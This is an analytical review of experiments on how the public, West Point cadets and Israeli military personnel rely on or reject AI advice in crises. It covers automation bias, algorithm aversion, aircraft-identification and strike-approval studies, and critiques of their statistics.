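# Experiments on how officials, officers and publics decide in crises involving AI

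## What the experiments test and how they work

In crisis experiments on artificial intelligence (AI), researchers put people into an invented international confrontation, vary the part that AI plays in it, and record what the participants decide. Some participants are members of the public who answer a questionnaire. Others are officers, cadets or officials, who in some studies play national leaders in a game of several moves. The AI may supply advice or intelligence, or control weapons, the participants' own or a rival's. The researchers want to know whether people judge a crisis differently when AI is present, and in which direction.

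Armed forces already work with such systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that US Central Command made heavy use of the Maven Smart System, software that helps to identify targets, in the war against Iran, and got information to commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. Erskine and Miller, in *Computer says, "war"?* (2026), expect AI to play a part in the earlier decision whether to fight at all. This could happen through automated self-defence, where a state in effect leaves the start of fighting to a machine, or through decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend an action that a person may accept or reject.

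The answer matters to theories that treat war as a failure of bargaining. In the version that the political scientist James Fearon made standard in the 1990s, two states dispute something worth 1 in total. State A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost each side c. A can expect p − c from a war, so it accepts any settlement worth at least that much to it, and B will concede anything up to p + c. If the two sides agree about p, some settlement is always better for both than fighting, because war is costly. If A puts its chances at a and B puts A's chances at b, a settlement acceptable to both exists only when a − b is no greater than 2c.

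Suppose the true probability that A wins is 0.5 and war costs each side 0.1. Both sides then prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. If an AI system puts A's chances at 0.75 and A's leaders believe it, they refuse anything below 0.65. B offers at most 0.6, so the two go to war. War also follows if 0.75 is the leaders' own guess and they ignore a system that gives the correct figure. In both cases, the leaders' use of the system's output determines what information enters the bargaining.

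A rival's use of AI can also make information harder to interpret. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) took experts through a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When the experts heard that China might have taken humans out of its decisions, they could no longer tell whether anyone had intended a given Chinese move.

### Over-reliance and rejection

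Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists split it into two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong instruction from the machine, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

An early experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka, described in *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA, shows both. Eighty students flew a computer simulation in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka made the aid miss six events and give a wrong instruction on six others, and told the students that it was fallible but that their gauges and map were always right. On average, students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of the six unannounced events,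 against 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet over all 100 events the students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84. A machine can cause automation bias and still improve performance overall, which an experiment that showed people only the machine's mistakes would miss.

The article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which a person follows the machine without looking at easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. The weak form looks like negligence and is easier to imagine in a crisis, when people lack time to look.

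During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile units misclassified two coalition aircraft as threats and shot them down, killing three people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces the shootdowns partly to doctrine and rote training that taught operators to react fast and trust the system. In some of the incidents, the system was waiting for human approval and a person gave it.

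Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's advice even when it is right or better than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the phenomenon. In its first study, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. Before they began, some watched a statistical model make 15 predictions, some made 15 of their own, some did both, and some did neither. Each person then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to ten dollars. Across five studies, the model forecast better than people did, but people who had seen it forecast were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat the human. Participants forgave a human more readily than a model for the same mistake.

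Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin sort each response to advice by whether the advice was right and whether the person took it. Taking wrong advice counts as automation bias, refusing right advice counts as algorithm aversion, and the other two combinations count as sound judgment. The two errors are separate, so one person can make both. They concede that their measure of refusal is ambiguous, because someone who ignores a correct machine may distrust machines or may simply be sure of their first answer. Comparing the machine with a human adviser helps to distinguish these explanations, since someone who is simply sure of their answer will ignore both.

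Writers on military AI often illustrate algorithm aversion with the USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian small boats in the Persian Gulf, this American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus service to Dubai. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* that the attack killed 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced naval radar and missile-control system in the world. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but that the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

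The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) supports half of this. The ship's data tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily. The crew member who called out its altitude reported a rapid descent, although his own display would have shown a climb, and the officer who advised the captain passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the crew member was sure an Iranian F-14 fighter was attacking, his mind rejected whatever did not fit.

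The crew misread or ignored correct readings, but they did not overrule an identification by Aegis, because the system wasn't built to make one. Admiral William Crowe, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another.

The computer system also contributed to the error. *The Fog of War* (Cox 2018), a US Navy historian's account, explains that the captain asked about the aircraft using a track number that the computer had since given to an American jet, which really was descending. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdown as evidence for another theory, that accidents begin in the way armed forces buy and develop software. The commanders who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crowe doubted that it was decisive,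 but General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

The Vincennes crew rejected correct output, but stress, expectation, a poor display and a reused number all pushed them toward that mistake. Nobody can rerun the event with one of these factors removed, but experimenters can do something close to that with an invented crisis.

### Three ways to run an invented crisis

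Suppose a patrol boat from country A sinks in a strait that A disputes with country B. A's government receives a report that gives an 80% probability that B laid a mine on purpose and recommends a strike on B's naval port. The government can protest, blockade the port or strike it.

In a survey experiment, researchers give this story to, say, 1,000 people. A random half read that an AI system wrote the report, and the rest read that a team of analysts did. The feature the researchers vary, here the author of the report, is called the treatment. Because people are assigned at random, the two groups should be similar in age, politics and temperament, so a difference in their answers can be attributed to the wording. If 40% of the AI group and 34% of the analyst group choose the strike, the estimated effect is 6 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference is also about 6 points,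 so even with 1,000 people the effect is barely distinguishable from zero.

That arithmetic limits studies of the people whose decisions matter most, because officers and officials are scarce and busy. With 100 of them in each group, the margin in the strait example grows to about 13 points, and only a very large effect would be detectable. An elite sample consists of respondents who hold, or are training for, positions of official or military responsibility. Cadets count, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin defend using them on the ground that the US Army draws its senior leaders overwhelmingly from West Point, its military academy. A survey experiment can isolate the effect of a single phrase on a choice that somebody makes alone, but it cannot show how a cabinet argues its way to a decision or what happens after B replies.

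A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. A respondent might read descriptions of two AI systems for A's navy and pick the one they would rather rely on. The researcher randomly sets the features in each description, such as the error rate (1, 5 or 10%), whether a human must approve each strike, and whether the manufacturer is domestic or foreign. From several thousand such choices, the researcher can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers, on average, the chance that people pick a system. This design suits questions such as whether people care more about human approval or accuracy. But the averages depend on which features and values the researcher included. A preference between two lists of features is also weak evidence of what the same person would do in a crisis, when one system has already given its advice and the news is showing a burning ship.

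A wargame is a structured exercise in which people play decision-makers in an invented conflict. It becomes an experiment when the organisers assign the players at random to different conditions. For example, teams of five might play A's cabinet for an afternoon while umpires play B, with half of the teams receiving their reports from an AI system and the other half from human staff. The organisers can watch who defers to whom, what reasons the players give, and whether a blockade in the second move leads to a strike in the fourth, none of which a questionnaire captures.

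Playing in teams reduces the effective sample size, because members of a team influence one another. For many purposes the team is the unit to count, and 100 players make only 20 teams. Even if seven of the ten AI teams struck and only three of the other ten did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide nearly one time in five. An exercise without random assignment can still generate ideas, as Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop did, but it has no comparison group for measuring what AI changed.

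### Trust, advice and escalation

Researchers using any of these methods can record three outcomes, which readers often confuse. Stated trust is what people say about AI when asked. Following advice means acting on a particular recommendation, for instance by changing a first answer after hearing it. Choosing to escalate means moving to a more forceful or wider stage of the conflict, such as from the protest to the strike.

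Skitka's students guessed that the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. By this measure they trusted the machine too little, yet they followed it into error about four times out of six. Because attitudes and behaviour can differ in this way, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of how people choose between AI and humans, codes them as separate kinds of result.

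Deference to AI is even less directly linked to escalation, because a government that defers to its software escalates only if the software recommends force. If the report in the strait crisis had recommended a protest, automation bias would have kept the peace, while a minister who distrusted machines might have escalated. In experiments where the AI belongs to the rival, participants receive no advice, and researchers measure directly whether they retaliate.

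### What researchers expected to find

The literature offers four conflicting expectations. One is that people will defer to the machine. Erskine and Miller argue that people increasingly mistake language models (AI systems trained on text that answer prompts with text) for things that reason and seek the truth, and that this adds to an existing readiness to defer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin list reasons why officers in particular might rely too much on AI: they are under pressure to decide fast, they are acutely aware of their own limits, and they have too little technical training to know the system's limits. They also present the counterargument that military education teaches people to use such tools with care. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, caution that research on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated systems, remains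 limited in modern AI workplaces, so much of this expectation rests on studies of older kinds of automation.

Others expect distrust. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that in research on algorithm aversion people grow warier of algorithms as the stakes rise, and the stakes in war are among the highest. The finding by Dietvorst and his co-authors also suggests that people will distrust a system they have seen fail. But survey respondents who read about an invented system once have never seen it fail, so a short survey may well understate the distrust that builds up in use.

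Evidence from outside the military suggests that attitudes to AI depend on the setting. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pools 440 results from 76,142 people and finds consumers mildly averse to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The size of the aversion depends heavily on context and often on how researchers studied it. According to a summary by the business school MIT Sloan, the framework behind *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* holds that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment. On that account, an officer might welcome a machine's view on what type of aircraft is approaching, but it is much less clear that they would welcome its judgment about what a particular foreign leader will tolerate.

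One reason to expect AI to speed up escalation is that automated defences could respond to one another before anyone has time to intervene. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that people tend to see more intent in a rival's actions than there is, and that belief in AI's accuracy could strengthen this tendency, so that leaders mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. In their workshop, however, using AI took time. Experts who were offered an AI assistant that proposed military options wanted to know how it worked and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room.

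Finally, AI might change nothing. People may care about what the advice is and how well its source has performed, but care little whether the source is a machine. The West Point cadets, for example, revised their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm. This expectation is the hardest to confirm, because when two groups of officers answer alike, the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Only the margin of error shows how large an effect the study could have missed.

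## Identifying aircraft with AI advice: the public in nine countries and West Point cadets

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,016 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones with the help of an adviser. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point. Participants do not approve strikes, a separate decision that other researchers have studied. Nobody can prove whether B laid the mine in the invented strait, but each aircraft in this test is either friendly or hostile, so the researchers can count how often people take wrong advice.

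### The task

Respondents first learn to distinguish their own country's aircraft from the adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They then identify five practice aircraft with no time limit and find out immediately whether they were right. Respondents learn from the practice how good they are at the task, and the researchers use it to measure their ability.

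Respondents then identify ten more aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. The first five are partly covered, but enough is visible to identify them using a guide. The last five are harder because some have one of the three features completely hidden, so even a careful person can't always work out the answer.

After each answer, respondents see an opinion from a "team member". The screen shows whether this adviser is an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it identifies the aircraft as friendly or hostile, and whether it has had "extensive testing and training" in identifying aircraft under these conditions or is still going through it. Respondents then see their first answer again and give a final one. The researchers record a switch whenever the two answers differ.

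The advice varies in its source (AI or human), its stated level of testing and its correctness. Each takes two values, which makes eight conditions. In the ninth, respondents see a message that the team could not reach them, and their first answer stands. The computer picks a condition at random for every aircraft, so over ten trials a person typically receives advice four or five times from an AI and about as often from a human, and receives no advice about once.

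Chance also decided whether the advice was correct, so every adviser was right about half the time, no better than a coin toss between the two options, regardless of the on-screen description of its testing. Respondents had no easy way to discover this. In the experiments on trust in machines reviewed in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, participants typically learn how well they and the machine are performing as they go, for instance by seeing the correct answer after each decision. Here respondents got feedback on their own skill during practice, but they could judge the adviser only by a sentence about its testing.

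### When to change an answer

Whether it is sensible for a person to switch to an adviser's answer depends on the accuracy of both. Suppose the person identifies an aircraft correctly with probability p, the adviser does so with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about a two-way choice, exactly one of them is right. The probability that only the adviser is right is q(1 − p), or q − pq, and the probability that only the person is right is p(1 − q), or p − pq. When they disagree, the adviser is therefore more likely to be right exactly when q is greater than p.

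Cadets identified an average of 77% of aircraft correctly during practice. Over 1,000 aircraft, an adviser with 90% accuracy will disagree with a cadet at that level about 284 times and be right in 207 of those cases, so the cadet should switch to the adviser's answer. An adviser with 60% accuracy will disagree with the same cadet about 446 times and be right in only 138 cases, so the cadet should not switch. The comparable members of the public averaged 52% during practice. Someone at that level should switch even when the adviser has 60% accuracy, because the adviser is right in 288 of 496 disagreements.

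The rule holds even if the person and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes. They then disagree less often, but the adviser is still right in most of the disagreements only if q is greater than p. The rule assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which is true in the experiment but not in an air defence unit. It also uses a person's average accuracy, but people know when they saw an aircraft clearly and when they guessed, so a sensible person would switch more often on the hard ones.

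The experiment's advisers were right only half the time, so anyone better than chance would have done best to ignore them. Always following the advice would lower a cadet's accuracy from 77% to 50%, but a member of the public's only from 52% to 50%.

### The public and the knowledge curve

YouGov ran the survey in the United States and Russia, and Delta Poll ran it in China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each country's sample had about 1,000 people and represented the adult population, except in China and Russia, where the samples covered only urban adults. One reason Horowitz and Kahn gave for using the public was that the task falls to fairly junior personnel, and they saw no reason to expect such people to do it differently from anyone else.

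The public did little better than guessing. Respondents correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, when guessing would give 2.5. The standard deviation of their scores was 1.21, also close to the 1.12 expected from guessing. Many respondents evidently did not learn the three features, or did not try to. By the switching rule, such people lose almost nothing by taking advice, and they have good reason to take it from anyone who sounds competent.

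They changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. Describing the adviser as well tested raised this rate by only 1.7 percentage points for an AI and 1.6 points for a human. People switched most often after advice from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still being tested, they switched more often for the AI, perhaps because they expect an unfinished algorithm to make fewer errors than an analyst who is still being tested. Consistent with the switching rule, people also switched more often when the aircraft were harder to identify, by about 4 points, and when they had done worse in practice. Those who got no practice aircraft right switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

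Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what people know about AI, and predicted a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding. They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to use it with good judgment. To test this, they built an index of "AI background" from 0 to 1. Familiarity with the topic and experience of using or programming AI systems each made up two-fifths, and two quiz questions made up the remaining fifth. One question asked respondents to pick the true statements about AI from a list, and the other asked for the main types of machine learning.

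As predicted, the estimated probability of switching after AI advice rises and then falls as scores on the index increase. With other characteristics held at their averages, it is 20% at the lowest score, climbs to 25%, and drops to 16% at the highest score. The quiz scores and the experience questions give similar curves. For familiarity, the probability goes from 19% to 29% and back to 22%, so the people most familiar with AI still switched somewhat more than the least familiar.

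The evidence is stronger for the rise in switching than for the fall. In the fitted equation, an index score of x adds 1.289x − 1.547x² to the log-odds of switching, which peaks at x = 0.42, but three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. The 16% figure appears to be for a score of 1. The highest score anyone obtained was 0.86, where the equation gives about 19%, so by this equation the most knowledgeable respondents were about as likely to switch as the least knowledgeable. Simple averages put the peak much lower, near the middle of the sample. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both quiz questions fully right.

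A larger difficulty is that the curve counts every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so it does not measure automation bias alone. In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn look at the switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of these switches that were corrections rose from about half to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This is better evidence that knowledge helps people use advice well, although it concerns only part of the sample. The experiment also did not assign AI knowledge at random, and people who know more about AI may also be more attentive or better at puzzles.

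### The cadets

Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets from a compulsory introductory course in international relations, so those invited were not limited to one field of study. The 236 who finished the survey received bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The researchers compared them with the 702 respondents in the 2022 data who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups were about 22 years old on average. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the public group, and more of them were studying science or engineering.

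The researchers tested competing predictions about whether cadets would show more automation bias than the public or less. In either case, they expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion.

The cadets changed their answers less often than the public. Cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%), while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. Cadets switched in 6.5% of trials with an AI and 6.1% with a human analyst, and the public in 12.1% and 11.1%.

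These rates are hard to reconcile with others in the same paper. Its summary tables give an overall switching rate of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The tables may cover all ten aircraft and the text only the five easier ones. The counts of advice taken on the easier aircraft fit the lower rates, but if this explanation is right, the public changed about a third of its answers on the harder aircraft, a much bigger effect of difficulty than Horowitz and Kahn found. The 23% matches their figure for the whole nine-country sample. Cadets switched less often than the public in both sets of figures, about 60% as often in the tables and 56% as often in the text.

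### How often people followed wrong advice

The researchers measured automation bias directly by counting how often respondents switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice when identifying the easier aircraft, where they could check the answer for themselves. Cadets did this 20 times and the public 143 times. The researchers divided these counts by 516 and 1,592 trials, which gives rates of 3.9% and 9.0%.

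A separate regression, which estimates the difference between the groups while adjusting for their other characteristics, gives 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The two pairs of figures describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The 236 cadets saw five easier aircraft each, 1,180 in total, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so about 524 trials should have come with AI advice. The paper's 516 must therefore include nearly all of them, even the half in which the AI was right, whereas the regression uses only the trials with wrong advice. Dividing 20 by half of 516 gives 7.8%, and the same calculation for the public gives 18.0%, close to the regression's estimates.

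Even the regression's denominator is too broad for some purposes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the human's, because there is nothing to choose when the two agree. Wrong advice matches a wrong first answer, so it can mislead only people who were right at first, and the cadets were right more often. If both groups did as well on the easier aircraft as they had in practice, 77 of every 100 cadets who received wrong advice could have been misled, and about 8 of those 77 (11%) were. Among the public, 52 of every 100 could have been misled, and about 18 of those 52 (35%) were.

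| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Easier trials with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Easier trials with wrong AI advice and a right first answer (rough estimate) | 11% | 35% |

By this rough estimate, the cadets' advantage is about threefold instead of twofold. The regression figures have wide margins of error (4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public).

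The choice of denominator matters much more for algorithm aversion. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that both groups refused good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. But only about half of the trials came with correct advice. Counting only those trials, both groups refused it roughly nine times out of ten. That is hard to believe, because participants' first answers were often right, and in those cases they already agreed with correct advice and had nothing to change.

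Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only the trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. Random advice contradicts a two-way answer half the time, so this filter should have left about 260 cadet trials, but there are 516. For cadets to have rejected the AI's advice 229 times, they would also have had to misidentify nearly nine in ten of the aircraft on which they received correct advice, yet they got more than three-quarters right in practice. Most likely, the majority of these "rejections" were cases where the cadet and the AI agreed. If so, we can learn very little about algorithm aversion from the figures, and the near-identical rates are no evidence that training leaves aversion unchanged.

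### Better calibrated, or better at identifying aircraft?

Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' lower rate of error as a sign that they are better calibrated, meaning that their trust in an AI system more closely matches its real accuracy. The difference in practice scores may be a simpler explanation. If cadets and civilians all believed the AI was right 70% of the time, then under the switching rule a cadet with 77% accuracy should never give way to it and a civilian with 52% accuracy always should. The two groups would behave very differently despite trusting the AI equally. They did score almost the same on the paper's general index of trust in AI, 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public.

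Cadets also switched about half as often as the public when the adviser was a human analyst. If a special understanding of AI explained why cadets switched less, the difference should have appeared mainly when the adviser was an AI. The cadets may have been surer of their own answers, with some justification.

The regression is meant to account for this by controlling for each person's practice score, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. With these controls, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice are still about 0.4 times the public's. This difference is statistically significant at around the 1% level and is the best evidence in the paper that skill alone does not explain the gap.

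Controlling for practice scores probably removes only part of the effect of skill, because five yes-or-no questions measure skill badly. Among the public, whose scores are close to what guessing would produce, perhaps a quarter of the variation in practice scores reflects real differences in ability, and the rest is luck. The estimated effect of West Point therefore probably still includes some of the effect of the cadets' greater skill. In the regression, practice scores have almost no relation to following wrong advice, but the nine-country study, with far more data, found that they did matter.

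The strongest argument for calibration is that the cadets, unlike the public group, gave more weight to the adviser that sounded more reliable from its stated level of testing. Skill alone would not make them treat the two kinds of adviser differently, and the US Army wants its officers to weigh advice this way. In this experiment, however, the stated level of testing was unrelated to how often the adviser was right. Relying on such statements would serve the cadets well only in an army whose suppliers describe their testing honestly.

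Experiments on other people show that reasonable skill does not always protect against bad advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 participants a rapid series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, then asked how one of them had been marked. A robot gave a random opinion, and the participants could change their answer. Their first answers were right 72% of the time, not far below the cadets' practice score, but they reversed themselves in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy when it disagreed fell to 54%. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed themselves in 67% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in the face of disagreement fell from 65% to 41%.

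Part of the contrast again comes from different denominators. Holbrook and colleagues count only disagreements, which make up about half of all trials when advice is random. If people almost never change an answer that the adviser shares, the public's rate of 11.6% to 23% per trial in the aircraft study is equivalent to roughly 23% to 46% per disagreement, and the cadets' rate to 13% to 28%. These are still lower than the rates with the robot.

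The remaining difference may come from what the participants knew. Those who faced the robot had to rely on their memory of something they had seen for less than a second, and nobody told them whether they were right. Their average confidence in their first answers was about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100, and those who changed their answers had been less confident than those who kept them. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The cadets had a guide to check the aircraft against and had just been told, five times, whether they were right. People who know how accurate they are can apply the switching rule more easily, and this may matter as much as knowing how AI works.

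### Other differences between the groups

The public took the survey in 2022, around the time that chatbots became widely known, and the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that aircraft look the same whenever one does the task, and that the average person's knowledge of AI has probably not changed much. The first point holds for recognising wing tips, but the word "algorithm" may have suggested something different to a student in 2022 than to one who had used a chatbot for two years. The researchers accept that some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background come from this later exposure.

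The public group is also international, while the cadets attend an American academy, so American students in 2025 would have been a fairer comparison. Motivation may differ too. The cadets volunteered for a survey that their course director sent them about a skill officers need, so they had reasons to concentrate. The poll respondents don't seem to have concentrated much, since they scored 52% on untimed questions with two possible answers, even though they had the guide and got feedback after each answer.

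Cadets did make fewer errors of this kind than young civilians. The paper suggests that military education and training in AI produce the difference, but the evidence for this is weak. West Point selects its students and trains them in many things at once, so the difference could have other causes. The cadets scored almost twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI, and 33 of the 236 answered both quiz questions correctly. If AI education were responsible, people with more of it should follow wrong advice less often. But in the regression, AI background has no detectable relation to following wrong advice, and the small estimate is in the opposite direction.

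The knowledge curve does not settle the matter either. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets are further along it than the public, on the way to well-judged reliance. The cadets' average score is 0.41, on an index that gives more weight to the quiz than the original did. That score is past the peak, where people are most inclined to switch, in the raw averages from 2022, but almost exactly at the peak in the fitted equation.

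Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) went further than the study, which did not train anyone. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the cadets' results. To find out, researchers would have to give an AI course to a randomly chosen half of a group of cadets, then test both halves. Horowitz told the same outlet that the cadets' preparation is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Sergeants, or officers who left the academy twenty years ago, might do worse, or might do better because they have seen equipment fail.

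The type of decision also matters. In an experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, participants were strongly averse to a replica of a real targeting system, especially when many civilians might die (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*).

The aircraft test also measures only one side of automation bias. It can detect errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which they miss something because the system did not flag it. The condition without advice does not test for omission, because participants read on screen that the team is out of contact and get no chance to reconsider. Silence from a system that is supposed to be working implies that all is well. Cadets who are sceptical of an AI that calls an aircraft hostile might be just as likely as Skitka's students to overlook something the AI has not flagged.

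## Approving a strike on AI advice: Israeli, American and Australian experiments

Participants in the aircraft task only had to say whether an aircraft was friendly. Someone who approves a strike also decides that people will die, possibly including bystanders, and may never learn whether the intelligence was right. In *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross gave that decision to 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a copy of a real targeting system. The participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from a human than when it came from AI. Two American experiments with a robot adviser seem to show the opposite, and an Australian one found no detectable effect of AI.

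### Gospel and Lavender

Much of the fear that officers will defer to targeting software comes from two Israeli tools, Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel") and Lavender. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) acknowledges using both. Its statement, first published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, describes Habsora as software that combines data from separate sources and suggests physical objects for an analyst to look into (IDF, 2024). The IDF first used Habsora in an operation in 2021. The statement describes Lavender as a database that links existing intelligence about members of armed groups in Gaza.

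The IDF denies that Habsora or Lavender selects targets. Its rules require an analyst to examine each Habsora suggestion independently and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target. An operational commander, who is never the analyst, then decides whether to strike. Being listed in Lavender is not enough to make someone a target.

The journalist Yuval Abraham gave a very different account in +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) summarised his report but could not verify it. The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, that its list of potential targets held as many as 37,000 people at one point, and that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate. An extract in Longreads (2024) quotes an officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was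 male.

If 90% accuracy means that nine in ten people on the list were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

Abraham returned to the subject in *NAZA*, a film made with Rachel Szor and named after the IDF's acronym for collateral damage. According to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), the film draws on testimony from 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel. In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, the IDF replied that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions, and complained that the filmmakers had not shown it the film.

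In both accounts, software points to people or places and a human approves each strike, but the accounts disagree about how carefully the human looked. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The defence think tank RUSI notes that the IDF has not described how Habsora creates targets, or what happens when analysts disagree with its output. The IDF's statement also does not say how often analysts reject a suggestion or how long they spend on one, so outsiders cannot measure how far analysts deferred to the software.

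### A replica in front of Israeli personnel

Legal and ethical scholars often assume that people will rubber-stamp whatever a targeting system recommends. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that these scholars have little evidence for this and tend to overlook the opposite possibility, algorithm aversion.

 

The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a pre-publication description of the project, outlines experiments in which military personnel assess intelligence about a target in simulated scenarios. The intelligence comes from either an AI system or human analysts. The personnel might defer to the AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer the analysts because they know the AI has limits and are unsure who would answer for its mistakes.

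To make the AI condition realistic, the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a system that a military uses for targeting. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when human intelligence officers recommended it than when the system did, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In some conditions, the researchers added "explainable AI" features, which show the basis for a recommendation. According to a reader who summarised the paper in the comments on Schneier's blog, the second experiment showed three pieces of source data with each scenario. The preference for human intelligence then shrank.

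According to Shereshevsky's essay, the extra detail eliminated the gap, but according to the paper's abstract, it only reduced the aversion. Neither reports the size of the effect. If each experiment had about 1,000 participants who gave one answer each, it could have missed a real gap of several points.

A simple model shows why the gap might widen as expected civilian harm rises. Suppose a participant believes with probability t that the target is a real militant, values a successful strike at v, and weighs the expected civilian harm at c on the same scale. The participant approves if tv is greater than c, which means t must be greater than c/v. If the participant puts t at 0.9 for a human officer's intelligence and 0.8 for the AI's, they approve both recommendations when c/v is 0.5 but only the officer's when c/v is 0.85.

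In this model, a small, constant difference in trust changes decisions only in hard cases, so participants need not become more suspicious of machines as the stakes rise. Detail that raises t for the AI to 0.9 would close the gap. Alternatively, people may trust algorithms less when lives are at stake. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by asking participants how likely they think the target is to be real.

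The experiments also could not test whether participants relied on the machine more than its accuracy warranted, because an invented strike has no correct answer. They measured only whether participants relied on it more or less than on a human. Suppose officers approve 70% of the strikes that analysts propose and 60% of those that software proposes, but only half the strikes in each group have legitimate targets. These officers trust the software less than the analysts but still approve too many of its proposals. The finding of no automation bias therefore rules out special deference to machines, but participants may still defer too much to intelligence from any source.

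Rejecting the AI's advice is an error only if its intelligence is at least as good as the officers'. Participants who had read about Lavender may have had good reason to doubt that it was.

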